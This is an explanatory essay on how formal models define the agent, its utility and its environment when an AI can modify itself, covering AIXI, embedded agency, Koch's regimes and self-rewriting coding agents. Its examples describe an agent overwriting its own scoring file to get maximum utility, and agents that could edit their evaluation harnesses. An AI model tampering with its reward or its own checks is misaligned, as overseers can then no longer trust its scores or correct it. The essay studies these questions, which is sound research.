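# How to define the agent, its utility and its environment in models of self-modifying AI

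## The standard model of an agent and why self-modification strains it

A self-modifying AI is a system whose own operation can change the program, goals or hardware behind its later behaviour. Researchers study such systems with formal models in which an agent picks actions that score well by some rule, and ask whether the agent would rewrite the rule, protect it or be indifferent. Before proving anything, the modeller has to choose what counts as the agent, what its utility function is, what that function measures, and where the environment begins. The answer depends heavily on these choices, which together make up the model's framing.

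Software that edits itself already exists. The coding agent in *SelfSearch* (2026) can modify its whole code repository, including its instructions and tools, while the runtime stores the record of its behaviour where the agent cannot edit it. Most of the theory, though, starts from a model in which an agent cannot modify itself, and later work amends that model piece by piece.

### The cycle of action and percept

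In the standard model, an agent and an environment interact only by exchanging actions and percepts. At each time step, the agent outputs one action from a finite set, and the environment then returns one percept from another finite set.

A cleaning robot in an office building can serve as an example. Its actions are moving its wheels, switching its vacuum on or off, and pressing keys with a small arm. Each percept is a camera image and a reading from a dirt sensor. The program that steers the robot runs on a computer in a cupboard down the corridor, and the robot can log in to that computer. The login becomes relevant once the notation is in place. The notation below is a lightly simplified form of the field's standard notation, as used in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016).

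A history is the sequence of actions taken and percepts received so far:

h = a₁e₁a₂e₂ … aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁

A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history:

aₜ = π(h)

A policy gives an action for every possible history, so a robot that learns over a month which corridor gets muddy on Mondays has not changed its policy in this sense. The policy already assigned a different action to the longer history.

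A belief is the agent's probabilities for the next percept, given the history and its action:

ρ(eₜ | h, aₜ)

Everitt and colleagues require the belief to give every percept a nonzero probability, so that the agent can still make predictions whatever it observes. The policy determines the actions and the belief gives the probability of each percept, so together they fix a probability for every possible future.

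A utility function, in this model, scores histories by how desirable they are:

u(h), a number between 0 and 1

For the robot, the utility might be the fraction of the floor that looks clean in the latest image. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents with a numerical reward, is a special case in which each percept consists of an observation and a reward, and the utility of a history is the last reward received. Everitt and colleagues prefer the general form because a utility function can take the agent's actions into account, which can help when the agent could tamper with its reward signal.

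Discounting makes later utility count for less. Each further step shrinks by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. If h₁ is the history one step from now, h₂ the history two steps from now, and so on, the total is

u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + … , which is at most 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, a robot that sees a spotless floor forever collects a total discounted reward of 10, of which only about 3.5 comes from steps after the tenth.

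The value function is the expected discounted sum of future utility. It has a compact form that refers to itself:

V(π, h) = E[u(h′) + γV(π, h′)]

Here h′ is the history h followed by the action that π picks and the percept that comes back, and E is the average over those percepts according to the belief. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value for any history.

Three features of this last line cause trouble later. The same π appears on both sides, so the policy that acts now also acts at every later step. A single u scores the whole future. The environment enters only through the percept at the end of h′.

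### AIXI

These definitions do not settle where the belief should come from. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent and the starting point of many models of self-modification, has an answer. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents it as the union of two theories, Ray Solomonoff's account of universal prediction and the decision theory of an agent that maximises expected utility. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, each written as a program q of length ℓ(q) bits, and gives it the weight

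2^(−ℓ(q))

so that one extra bit of program halves the weight. It discards the programs that conflict with the history so far, then looks ahead through all sequences of actions and percepts up to a horizon, and takes the action with the highest expected sum of rewards, on the assumption that it will also choose the best action at each later step. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) puts this in one phrase: AIXI is an optimal policy for the mixture of all the environments in its class.

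Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI across all computable environments under those weights, though AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment. No computer can run AIXI, because the exact calculation never finishes. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

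### The robot logs in

Suppose the robot uses its login to the computer in the cupboard, which holds its control program, a file with the scoring rule, the model it predicts with, and the drivers that turn camera signals into images. None of these has a place in the standard model. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation, although an agent may well modify that implementation to gain computing power or to observe and act better. Everitt and colleagues mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and also a Mars rover that, without a login or any intention to change itself, drives into a rock and damages its computer.

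Suppose the robot replaces its control program with a faster one that has a bug and makes it turn in circles. In the equation for V, the old π still chooses every later action, so the predicted floors are equally clean with or without the replacement. A planner that relies on this equation has no reason to avoid the bad program. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent ignorant and observe that designers will typically build one if they think the agent's actions can't change the agent itself.

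*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turns the same problem into a small test. An agent on a grid can walk to a gold coin worth 50 points, and on the way it may drink a flask of whisky worth 5. The whisky raises its exploration rate, the share of its moves that are random, to 0.9, after which it has great difficulty reaching the coin. Some learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, estimate how well the agent would do if it followed the best policy from each position. That estimate assumes the agent could still walk straight to the coin after drinking, so the whisky appears to add 5 points with no drawback. The algorithm Sarsa instead estimates the results of the agent's actual behaviour, including its random moves, so it can learn that drinking the whisky leaves the agent worse off. Changing a single number inside the agent is enough to make the assumption of a fixed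 policy lead to the wrong choice.

Editing the scoring file raises a different problem. Suppose the robot keeps the floor at a score of 0.8, which with γ = 0.9 gives a value of 8. It could instead overwrite the file with a line that returns 1 whatever the history, and then park. Under the new file, that future has a value of 10. Under the old file, if the neglected floor would earn 0.1 at each step, its value is 1. Whether the edit is better than keeping the floor clean therefore depends on which file is used, and the standard model has no way to represent that choice because it contains a single u that nothing can alter. Arguments for goal preservation, the idea that an agent will protect its current goals, require adding a second utility function and specifying which of the two is used to evaluate the edit.

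The third assumption can fail even if the robot does not deliberately change its files. For example, the robot might knock over a bucket, sending water under the cupboard door and causing a memory fault that alters part of its control program. That change would not reach the agent through a percept. In a standard model, as Leike and colleagues describe it, neither the agent nor the environment has access to the internals of the other's computing device. This cannot be true of a program on an actual computer, because the computer is itself an object in the building where the robot operates.

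The standard model can still give the right expected values if it treats the edited robot as part of the environment. An environment may be any rule that turns actions into percepts, so it can be one in which, after the edit, the old policy's actions have no effect and another program moves the wheels. But the original policy then goes on issuing commands forever, and the model cannot represent the new program as the robot's successor, the version of the agent that acts after the change, rather than merely as something that happened to the robot. That loss may not matter for some purposes, but it matters a good deal for a theory of whether agents preserve themselves or their goals.

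### Dualistic and embedded agents

In a dualistic model, the agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and percepts. AIXI is the clearest case. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist because it adapts its actions to what it perceives, but nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. There is also a technical reason for the separation. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, so, as Genewein and colleagues point out, it lies outside its own hypothesis class. If AIXI controlled the cleaning robot, no amount of evidence would lead it to the exact hypothesis that the computer in the cupboard is running AIXI.

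Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. He can treat it as a function that takes button presses and returns pictures, and search for the best input. Emmy has no such function because she lives inside the world she is trying to improve, and her choice is itself a fact about that world.

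Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the environment she acts on and can be changed by it. Demski and Garrabrant list four characteristics of embedded agents, and the robot has all of them.

The robot has no well-defined input and output channels. The keyboard was meant as an output, but the robot can use it to reach its own program, and water can reach the program without passing through the camera. Copies make the channels even less clear. If an identical robot on the next floor has had the same experiences, the two will do the same thing, and it is unclear whether the first one controls one body or two. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

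An agent that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment. Bayesian reasoning, the method AIXI uses, begins with a set of complete hypotheses about the world and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. But a robot, for example, cannot store even one complete description of a building that includes the computer it runs on. A bigger computer would not help, because it would also be in the building. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as an automaton simulated within a finite region of an unbounded environment, so the environment has more capacity than any agent in it.

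The robot can reason about itself and improve itself, and both abilities create problems that Alexei doesn't face. If the robot knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will vacuum, it assigns zero probability to logging in. The usual way to evaluate logging in is to calculate how likely each outcome is given that action, which requires dividing by the action's probability. Here the result is 0/0, which is undefined. When the robot tries to improve itself, the changes may not help, and they may not preserve its original goals.

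The robot is also made of the same sort of parts as its environment. Alexei can treat himself as indivisible, but the robot's program is a set of files on a disk, which can fail or work against one another. For example, a route-planning routine that optimizes for speed above all else could defeat the purpose of the whole program.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these features as separate. The robot can improve itself because it is made of parts, and a world much larger than the robot can contain copies of it, which prevent its input and output channels from being well defined.

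Several groups have tried to make the formal models better fit embedded agents like Emmy. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring let the environment run the agent's program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces the environment with a universe that contains the agent's policy and its surroundings, so the agent has to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. The paper uses the word "decoupled" for dualistic agents.

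Researchers still use the dualistic model, for good reasons. Demski and Garrabrant write that AIXI gives them the kind of understanding of Alexei, their dualistic agent, that they would like to have of Emmy, their embedded one. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) deliberately keep a dualistic agent and give it special actions that change it, until the theory of embedded agency has firmer foundations. They note that in a fully embedded setting it may be impossible even to define a self-modification, because no clear line separates the agent from everything else. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an embedded agent is equivalent to an ordinary policy that exchanges actions and observations with an environment if, over some fixed number of steps, the surroundings affect the agent's internal state only through its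 designated inputs. A robot that can log in to its own computer does not meet this condition, though one that is locked out, in a dry building, might come close.

Anyone who models this robot therefore has to answer three questions before starting the mathematics. The first is whether the agent is the control program as it stood this morning, whatever program the computer is running, or the robot and computer together. The second is whether the agent's utility is the scoring file that the robot can edit or the rule that the designers first put there, and whether that rule scores camera images or the floors themselves. The third is whether the environment begins at the camera lens, at the cupboard door, or at no definite place.

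## What counts as self-modification

Self-modification is a change that an agent's own operation makes to its policy, its utility function or some other part of it. The cleaning robot may behave differently tomorrow because it has learned which corridor gets muddy on Mondays, because a technician has installed a new control program, or because it has logged in and installed that program itself. Only the last of these is self-modification. The agent need not intend the change. Everitt and colleagues also count the Mars rover's collision with a rock, because it changes the rover's policy. On that reading, the robot modifies itself if it knocks a bucket over into the cupboard, but not if a pipe bursts there.

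How much else falls under the definition depends on what one takes the policy to be and where one takes the agent to end.

### Actions that name the next policy

Everitt and colleagues represent the login by enlarging the agent's actions. Each action becomes a pair:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, pₜ₊₁)

Here ǎₜ is a world action, such as turning the wheels, and pₜ₊₁ is the name of a policy. A fixed rule ι (iota) assigns a policy to every name, and the policy with the chosen name selects the whole of the next action:

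πₜ₊₁ = ι(pₜ₊₁)

That next action contains a name as well, and so on. If the names are computer programs written as strings of bits, ι is the interpreter that runs them. The history now lists policies along with world actions and percepts:

ǎ₁π₂e₁ǎ₂π₃e₂ …

The policy π₂ comes before the percept e₁ because the agent commits to its next policy before it sees the result of its world action.

An agent that does not modify itself names its current policy again. A policy that does so after every history is non-modifying. If there is only one name, the agent cannot choose a different policy, and the model reduces to the standard one. In the full model, the agent can install any policy that has a name, at any step, without overcoming security or physical barriers. Everitt and colleagues exaggerate the agent's access deliberately. They want to know when an agent would refrain from harmful edits, which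 depends on how it values its future, and a guarantee that holds for an agent with unlimited access also covers one with fewer opportunities.

They also assume modification-independence: beliefs and utilities are the same for any two histories that differ only in the self-modifications they record. For beliefs, they call this mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But it excludes some things the robot could do at the terminal. If the robot replaces its camera driver, the next image depends on the edit, so a modeller who keeps the assumption has to treat that edit as a world action rather than a change of policy.

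In a parallel version of the model, the second half of each action is a utility function, and the agent's next policy is whatever is optimal for that function. Changing the utility function can bring about any change in behaviour that changing the policy directly could. This is because any policy of an agent that cannot modify itself is optimal for the utility function that gives 1 when the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise.

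It would be simpler to drop the names and let each action contain a policy directly, but that leads to a contradiction. A policy assigns an action to every possible history. If actions contained policies, histories would contain them too, and there would be at least as many histories as policies. With two or more actions to choose from, the number of ways to assign actions to histories is at least 2 to the power of the number of histories. Writing |Π| for the size of the set of all policies,

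|Π| ≥ 2^|Π| > |Π|

The last step applies Cantor's theorem that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. No set can be larger than itself, so the actions cannot contain all the policies.

Names avoid the contradiction, but they leave some policies without a name. For each name p, take the history in which the robot's first action is to stand still and install p, and the camera then shows an empty corridor. The policy named p prescribes some world action at that point. Define a new policy that prescribes driving forward there if the policy named p prescribes standing still, and prescribes standing still otherwise. The new policy differs from the policy named p for every p, so it has no name. The robot loses little, because whatever it types into the computer has to be a program, and it could not install a policy that no program computes.

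### A learner that never modifies itself

Q-learning, one of the algorithms in the whisky test, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state, and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the robot can turn east or west when it leaves the lift. Its estimates are 0.6 for east and 0.5 for west, and after each trip it moves the estimate for the chosen direction halfway towards the reward it received. (The full algorithm also counts later rewards and makes some random moves, which this example leaves out.) The robot turns east, finds little to clean and gets a reward of 0.2. The estimate for east drops to 0.4, so on its next trip the robot turns west.

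Textbooks on reinforcement learning usually define a policy as a map from states to actions. By that definition, the robot's own operation has changed its policy from "east" to "west".

In the standard model, as with the muddy corridor, the learning is already part of the policy. Anyone who knows the initial table and the update rule can write that policy down in advance:

- before any trip, turn east;
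- after a trip east with a reward of 0.2, turn west;
- after a trip east with a reward of 0.8, turn east again, since the estimate is now 0.7.

Everitt and colleagues therefore state that Q-learning and Sarsa make no policy modifications in their framework, even though the map from states to actions changes. The robot would modify its policy if it logged in and changed the size of its updates from one half to zero. It would then keep turning west after rewards that would make it turn east under the original policy.

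Even a robot that rewrites itself at every step can be redescribed as following one fixed function from histories to actions. In the policy-modification model, histories record the name of every policy the agent installs, so the function can be "find the last name in the history and do what that policy prescribes". (Before any name appears, it follows the initial policy.) This rule describes the computer in the cupboard, which runs whatever program it holds and never changes. So we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has modified itself. We can tell in this model only because the modeller has already decided that the agent is the program, not the machine that runs it.

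### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) defines self-modification as a change in a system's functional organisation that is caused by the system's own functioning and not only by outside intervention. Whether a change meets this definition always depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary, so the analyst has to state that boundary.

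The organisation has three kinds of component. Rules constrain what the system does, mechanisms transform rules, and criteria select or judge the transformations. In the Q-learning robot, the table of estimates is a rule, the procedure that moves an estimate halfway is a mechanism, and the reward serves as the criterion. In an ordinary dynamical system only the state x changes, by a law that stays put. Koch lets the organisation O change too, under the influence of the state and of the surrounding world W:

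(xₜ₊₁, Oₜ₊₁) = F(xₜ, Oₜ, Wₜ), where O consists of rules, mechanisms and criteria

Four regimes follow, according to the highest target that a change reaches.

| Regime | What changes | Koch's artificial example | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Only the state | An automaton with a fixed table of transitions | Follows a stored route |
| Local | A low-level rule | Parameter updates, if the optimiser belongs to the system | Revises its table of estimates |
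| Structural | A control rule or a mechanism | Architecture search, if it is integrated into the system | Rewrites its update procedure |
| Evaluative | A criterion that selected or judged changes | No uncontroversial current example | Overwrites its scoring file |

Koch's scheme now places the Q-learner in the local regime, whereas Everitt and colleagues find no self-modification in it. The two accounts agree on all the facts but use different concepts. For Koch, a rule is a relatively stable component of the system at one moment, while a policy over histories already contains everything the system would ever learn. If the table of estimates counts as part of the state x, Koch's scheme also classifies the Q-learner as "fixed". The policy-based notion is coarser. It is useful for asking whether an agent will stay within the behaviour its designers gave it, because it never counts learning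 as designed as a departure, but it is less useful for asking how deep a change goes.

New behavior alone doesn't show whether a change to the robot is local or structural, so Koch proposes transfer tests. A local modification should change what the system has learned but leave how it learns mostly the same, while a structural one should change how it learns across several tasks. If the robot moves to a different building and learns the new floor plan as quickly as before, its update procedure probably hasn't changed.

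Whether a change is blind or reflexive does not depend on its depth. A change is reflexive if the system represents the thing it changes, or the mechanism that changes it, and that representation helps to cause the change. If the robot reads its own source file, finds a slow routine and replaces it, the change is reflexive. If it knocks over the bucket and the water corrupts the same routine, the change is just as deep but blind. A system can also represent something about itself that it cannot change. For example, a person may learn about some property of their neurons from a brain scan but be unable to alter it. Koch also distinguishes what a system can read about itself from what its engineers can read about it. A designer may be able to open the scoring file whether or not the robot represents its own criterion.

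In the evaluative regime, selecting a change to the system's criterion requires some criterion that stays fixed during the selection. If the old criterion is used to approve its replacement, it still determines the revision. If a further criterion is used, that criterion and its relation to the old one have to be specified. Koch leaves open which criterion should be used and what would make the result the same system. Anyone building a formal model has to take a position on the first question when specifying which utility function is used to judge an edit.

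### Where the boundary runs

The training of a neural network shows how far the verdict depends on the boundary. An optimiser works out how the loss L, a measure of error, varies with the network's weights θ, and shifts the weights by a small step η in the direction that reduces it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

If the boundary is drawn around the network alone, something outside it changes the weights, and Koch counts this as modification of the network rather than self-modification by it. If the boundary also includes the optimiser, the same step is local self-modification. It is blind because the update runs without representing the rule it alters. A training pipeline may also include a search program that tries different network structures. Koch considers it defensible to call this structural self-modification if the search program, the network and the trigger that starts the search all belong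 to one system. If the search runs as an external service, the change again comes from outside. As long as the designers set the loss function and stay outside the boundary, none of these systems revises its own criterion.

Information from a conversation changes an ordinary language model's activations and context, but generally not its weights. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but the model does not run that process itself.

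Whether a change counts as self-modification depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. If the system is the entire office, the technician's visit to the cupboard is self-modification by the office. One might object that this makes the notion too elastic to be useful. Koch answers that widening the boundary changes the object of analysis and gives the original part no new power over itself. The description of the office may be correct, but it does not make the robot any more able to rewrite its program. The elasticity misleads when someone establishes a claim for the wide system and then applies it to the narrow one. Stating the boundary each time prevents this.

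### Coding agents that rewrite their own harness

A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, called the harness or scaffold, which feeds the model instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The harness is ordinary code, so an agent that can repair other people's programs can also edit its own harness. In the four systems examined most closely below, the language model's weights stay frozen while the agent evolves. The systems differ in how much of the rest of the agent can change.

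*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds on Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. The 2025 system replaces the proof with a test. It picks a coding agent from an archive, and that agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature and writes it into its codebase to create a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20 per cent for the initial agent.

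The agent can change its tools, prompts and workflow, but not the procedure that maintains the archive and selects parents, which Zhang and colleagues exclude from their definition of self-improvement. The agents run in a sandbox with time limits and cannot modify the host machine. The ethics statement limits modifications to the agent's own codebase "and evaluation harnesses", which, read literally, would let agents modify part of the scoring system. Either way, the researchers choose the benchmark used to select agents, so Koch classes the system as a structural transformation with selection criteria specified from outside.

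It is less clear that any single agent in the archive modifies itself. Each edit produces a new agent and leaves the old one available for later selection, so the run forms a branching tree. In the policy-modification model, each policy replaces the last, forming a single line. Zhang and colleagues also ran a single-line version that kept only the latest working agent, and found that one poor edit made later improvements harder. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes related systems that are closer to literal self-modification. Gödel Agent uses monkey patching, which replaces code in a running program, and Live-SWE-Agent alters its own tools while working on a task. The survey also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which keeps the tree and guides the search with a measure defined on all of an agent's descendants.

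*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that opens more of the improvement process to editing. In the original, a handcrafted step that no agent could alter turned test results into an instruction for the next edit. The successor merges the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the edits into one fully editable program. The evaluation protocols stay fixed, as does parent selection in the main experiments, although the researchers write that a fully self-referential algorithm should in principle leave both open to editing.

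One of their experiments comes close to the transfer test that Koch recommends. The researchers took programs that had evolved to predict whether conferences accept a paper and to design rewards for a simulated robot, and held the editing part fixed. They then gave it 50 attempts at a new task, building a grader for Olympiad mathematics. The initial editor had a median gain of zero, and editors from a customised Darwin Gödel Machine did little better. Editors from the new system made substantial gains, and almost all of the benefit came from transferring the editing part rather than the task-solving part. These editors had changed how they make improvements, which is what the structural regime requires.

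In the reward-design task, the agent writes reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. The agent's own score depends on how well the trained robot walks or how high it raises its torso, and the agent has no control over that measure. The task is therefore not evaluative self-modification, though it could easily be mistaken for it.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give this kind of framing a mathematical form. The agent at step k is a pair

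Aₖ = (M, Cₖ)

where M is the fixed language model and Cₖ is the harness, with its prompts, code, tools and orchestration. The agent generates a modification c from its failures, and a validation rule decides whether the modified agent takes over. Updates to the model's weights are outside the permitted scope, and the reward that scores each task is fixed. An adopted modification should raise the expected reward over the tasks that users bring:

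J(A) = the average, over user tasks t, of the expected reward of agent A on t

The main guarantees assume that the distribution of user tasks does not depend on the agent, so the old and new agents face the same mix of work. Suppose that 80 per cent of requests are easy and 20 per cent hard, and that an agent scores 0.9 on easy ones and 0.3 on hard ones, an average of 0.78. An update raises the scores to 0.95 and 0.4, which raises the average on the same mix to 0.84. But users who notice the improvement may start to bring harder problems. If the mix shifts to half and half, the average falls to about 0.68, although the new agent is better at both kinds of task. Cai and colleagues derive a correction for demand that responds to updates, but using it to approve an update requires a bound on the size of the shift before deployment. The assumption of a fixed task mix is easier to defend for a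 benchmark than for a product. Like modification-independence, it lets the modeller change the agent's internals while holding the outside world's response constant.

MOSS is a system that rewrites the source code of agents in production use and requires the user's approval before a new version goes live. The user is outside the software's boundary, but the system's own functioning still produces the change, so the change can count as self-modification under Koch's definition.

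*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that modifies a coding agent without evaluating it on a benchmark. ELITE generates seven proposals for improving the current agent and implements each one separately from the same starting code. The language model then reads the results and builds one descendant from the parts that fit together. The scaffold's source code may change only within a permitted scope. Fixed scripts check that each version stays within that scope, compiles and keeps the interfaces it needs. The agent can write forbidden edits, but the scripts discard them afterwards. In one run, the scripts rejected seven of 48 exploratory versions, one for touching files outside its scope and six because of false alarms in a type check.

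Removing the checks lowered the full system's average over three benchmarks from 76.1 per cent to 52.0 per cent, below the initial agent's 62.7 per cent. The checks test only whether a descendant works as a program. The frozen language model, following a structured prompt, judges which changes are worth keeping. Part of the criterion has thus moved inside the agent, into a component that the agent cannot edit.

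Ren and colleagues also mention the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves its evaluation criteria along with its agents. If those criteria determine which later edits survive, and the search that revises them is part of the system, the machine may belong to the evaluative regime, for which Koch gives no clear example. But it still uses task results to guide its evolution, so whether it belongs there would depend on whether a fixed measure of task success ultimately determines which changes survive.

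## The boundary between agent and environment

Koch's definition of self-modification depends on where the modeller draws the system's boundary, so it matters whether there is a correct place to draw it. The cleaning robot's boundary could be, for example, the edge of the control program, the case of the computer or the cupboard door. If something about the robot makes one of these correct, a modeller can choose the wrong one. Otherwise, two modellers may disagree about whether the robot modifies itself without either being mistaken.

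### Quantities that change with the boundary

Programs that learn to play video games receive the screen as a high-resolution image, which programmers usually shrink before passing it to the learning algorithm. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the shrinking can count as the last step of the environment or as the first step of the agent. The computation and the learned behaviour are the same either way. But the agent's state is different in the two descriptions, so anything the theory defines for each state can differ too.

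Jiang's smallest example has two situations, A and B, which occur equally often. The only action earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. For the robot, the action might be vacuuming, and A and B might be a dusty corridor and a clean one whose images look the same once shrunk. The learner can represent only one reward estimate for both situations, and that estimate is 0.5.

The agent's estimate of 0.5 is exactly right if the shrinking belongs to the environment, because the agent then faces a single situation in which the reward is 1 half the time. If the shrinking belongs to the agent, the environment contains two situations, worth 1 and 0, and the estimate is wrong in both. Many learning algorithms are designed to reduce the Bellman error, which is the gap between an estimate and the expected next reward plus the discounted estimate for the following step. This task has only one step, so the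 error is the gap between 0.5 and the expected reward.

The boundary also affects what one can prove about the learner. A standard theorem guarantees that the learned policy earns at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + ε′))

where v* is the expected reward of the best policy, C reflects how well the data cover the possible actions (1 here), ε is the error from limited data (0 here), and ε′ is the error that remains because the learner cannot represent the true values.

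| | Shrinking outside the agent | Shrinking inside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.5 | 1 in A, 0 in B |
| Mean squared Bellman error | 0 | 0.25 |
| Guaranteed reward | 0.5 | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 |

The guarantee in the right-hand column is worthless, since no reward in the example is below 0.

The best policy can change too. Jiang starts with a task that ends with a reward of 1 or 0. The probability p of getting 1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and depends on what the agent did earlier. He then changes the ending so that the agent reaches state A with probability p and state B otherwise, and gets 1 if it picks the action that matches the state. An agent that cannot tell the states apart does best to pick A's action every time. It still gets 1 with probability p and cannot distinguish the new task from the old one.

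Suppose one course of action gives p = 0.9 and another gives p = 0.6. An agent that cannot see the state should choose the first. An agent that can see the state is certain to get the 1 on either course, so its optimal policy may do anything beforehand, and recordings of its behavior would not help the agent that cannot see the state choose between them.

A simulator produces its chance events with a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output follows entirely from its starting value. If the state of the environment includes the generator, nothing in the simulation is random, and the optimal policy is that of an agent that knows every chance event in advance. Jiang calls this extreme case "boundary 0". Any task with random transitions can be described this way, because one can imagine drawing all the random numbers at the start.

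The expected total reward of a fixed policy, counted from the start of the task, is the same under every boundary. Anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the rewards, without specifying where the agent begins. The choice of boundary therefore doesn't change how clean the robot's present program keeps the floors. It can change how that program compares with the best the agent could have done, because the boundary determines which alternatives the agent has. Many theorems about self-modification concern optimal agents, so the choice of boundary affects them.

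Jiang also shows that one can sometimes remove the dependence on the boundary. For one standard learning algorithm, he restates the assumptions and guarantees only in terms of averages over naturally generated data, not the values of single situations, so whether they hold no longer depends on the boundary. He doesn't recommend discarding the older analyses, which are easier to work with. His boundaries all cut the same channel between the world and the learner at different points, and the learner cannot alter the shrinking step. His analysis therefore doesn't cover the robot, which can rewrite that step from the terminal.

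### Agency and reference frames

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, can be measured only relative to a reference frame. They take four conditions for agency from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009): individuality, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting in pursuit of it. A reference frame consists of one commitment for each condition.

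Individuality requires a boundary that separates the system from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or not, depending on the activity. Abel and colleagues also retell Jiang's neural-network example, in which the boundary could include the random-number generator and every layer of the network, or only the last few layers, with the early layers counted as environment. Their first premise is that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries and that key quantities, such as the optimal policy and the Bellman error, can change with the choice. They cite Jiang's Proposition 10 for the claim about key quantities, but it shows that no algorithm can reliably tell from a finite sample whether the learner can represent the true values. Jiang's examples and his list of boundary-dependent quantities do support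 the claim.

The system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Abel and colleagues use the causal test for agents from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) to make this distinction precise. The test's outcome depends on which variables the modeller includes, and the second premise is that in some cases one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another does not.

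The third condition, having a goal, is hard to apply because any system with outputs can be described as if it had one. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, has a similar problem. A reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits whatever the system does. Researchers exclude such answers with an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, or the philosopher Daniel Dennett's question of whether it is useful to describe the system as having goals. The third premise is that for nearly all systems, whether they meet this condition depends on a reference point of this kind.

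Adaptivity concerns whether inputs influence outputs in the right way. A robot that follows a fixed rule, turning left at a wall and driving straight otherwise, is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. The Q-learning robot raised the same issue, since whether it changes its policy or follows a fixed one depends on what "policy" means. Abel and colleagues conclude that many systems are adaptive in at least one frame and not adaptive in another.

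They then argue that, once the boundary is set, agency consists of the other three conditions together, so agency requires a commitment because each of those conditions does. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

For the boundary itself they mention two possible formal versions, a cut in a graph and a Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, information about the outside does not improve our predictions about the inside:

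P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket)

Camera images and motor commands might form a blanket around the robot's control program if they were its only connections to the building. Keystrokes at the terminal and water coming under the cupboard door also connect the two, so the blanket would have to include them. The criterion can be used to show that a proposed boundary misses a connection, but not to decide what should be inside, because the program, the whole computer and a single memory chip can each have a blanket.

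### Is the choice arbitrary?

The premises show that an observer has more than one choice. Abel and colleagues also call the choice arbitrary. If they mean that the system alone does not dictate the choice, the premises support them. If they mean that no choice is better than another, they would also need to show that neither evidence nor the model's purpose favours one, which they don't try to do. In their discussion they ask which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, a question that would have little point if all frames were equally good.

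Speed is the standard example of a frame-dependent quantity. A passenger who walks forward through a train moves at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground. Speed has one correct value once the frame is specified, so it is not arbitrary in the second sense.

The conclusion is also broader than the premises. It covers any measurement of any system's agency, but the second premise is only that two sets of variables disagree in some cases, and the fourth is only about many systems. Some systems may count as agents in every plausible frame. Humans are a likely example, and Kenton and colleagues write that their test reliably classifies humans as agents.

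Even if each condition for agency depends on the boundary, concluding that agency itself does requires a further assumption. For example, a system might be the source of its actions only under a wide boundary and have a goal only under a narrow one, in which case it would not be an agent under either boundary. The argument works if the commitments behind the conditions can vary independently, but they may not, because the last three conditions all concern a system that the boundary has already picked out.

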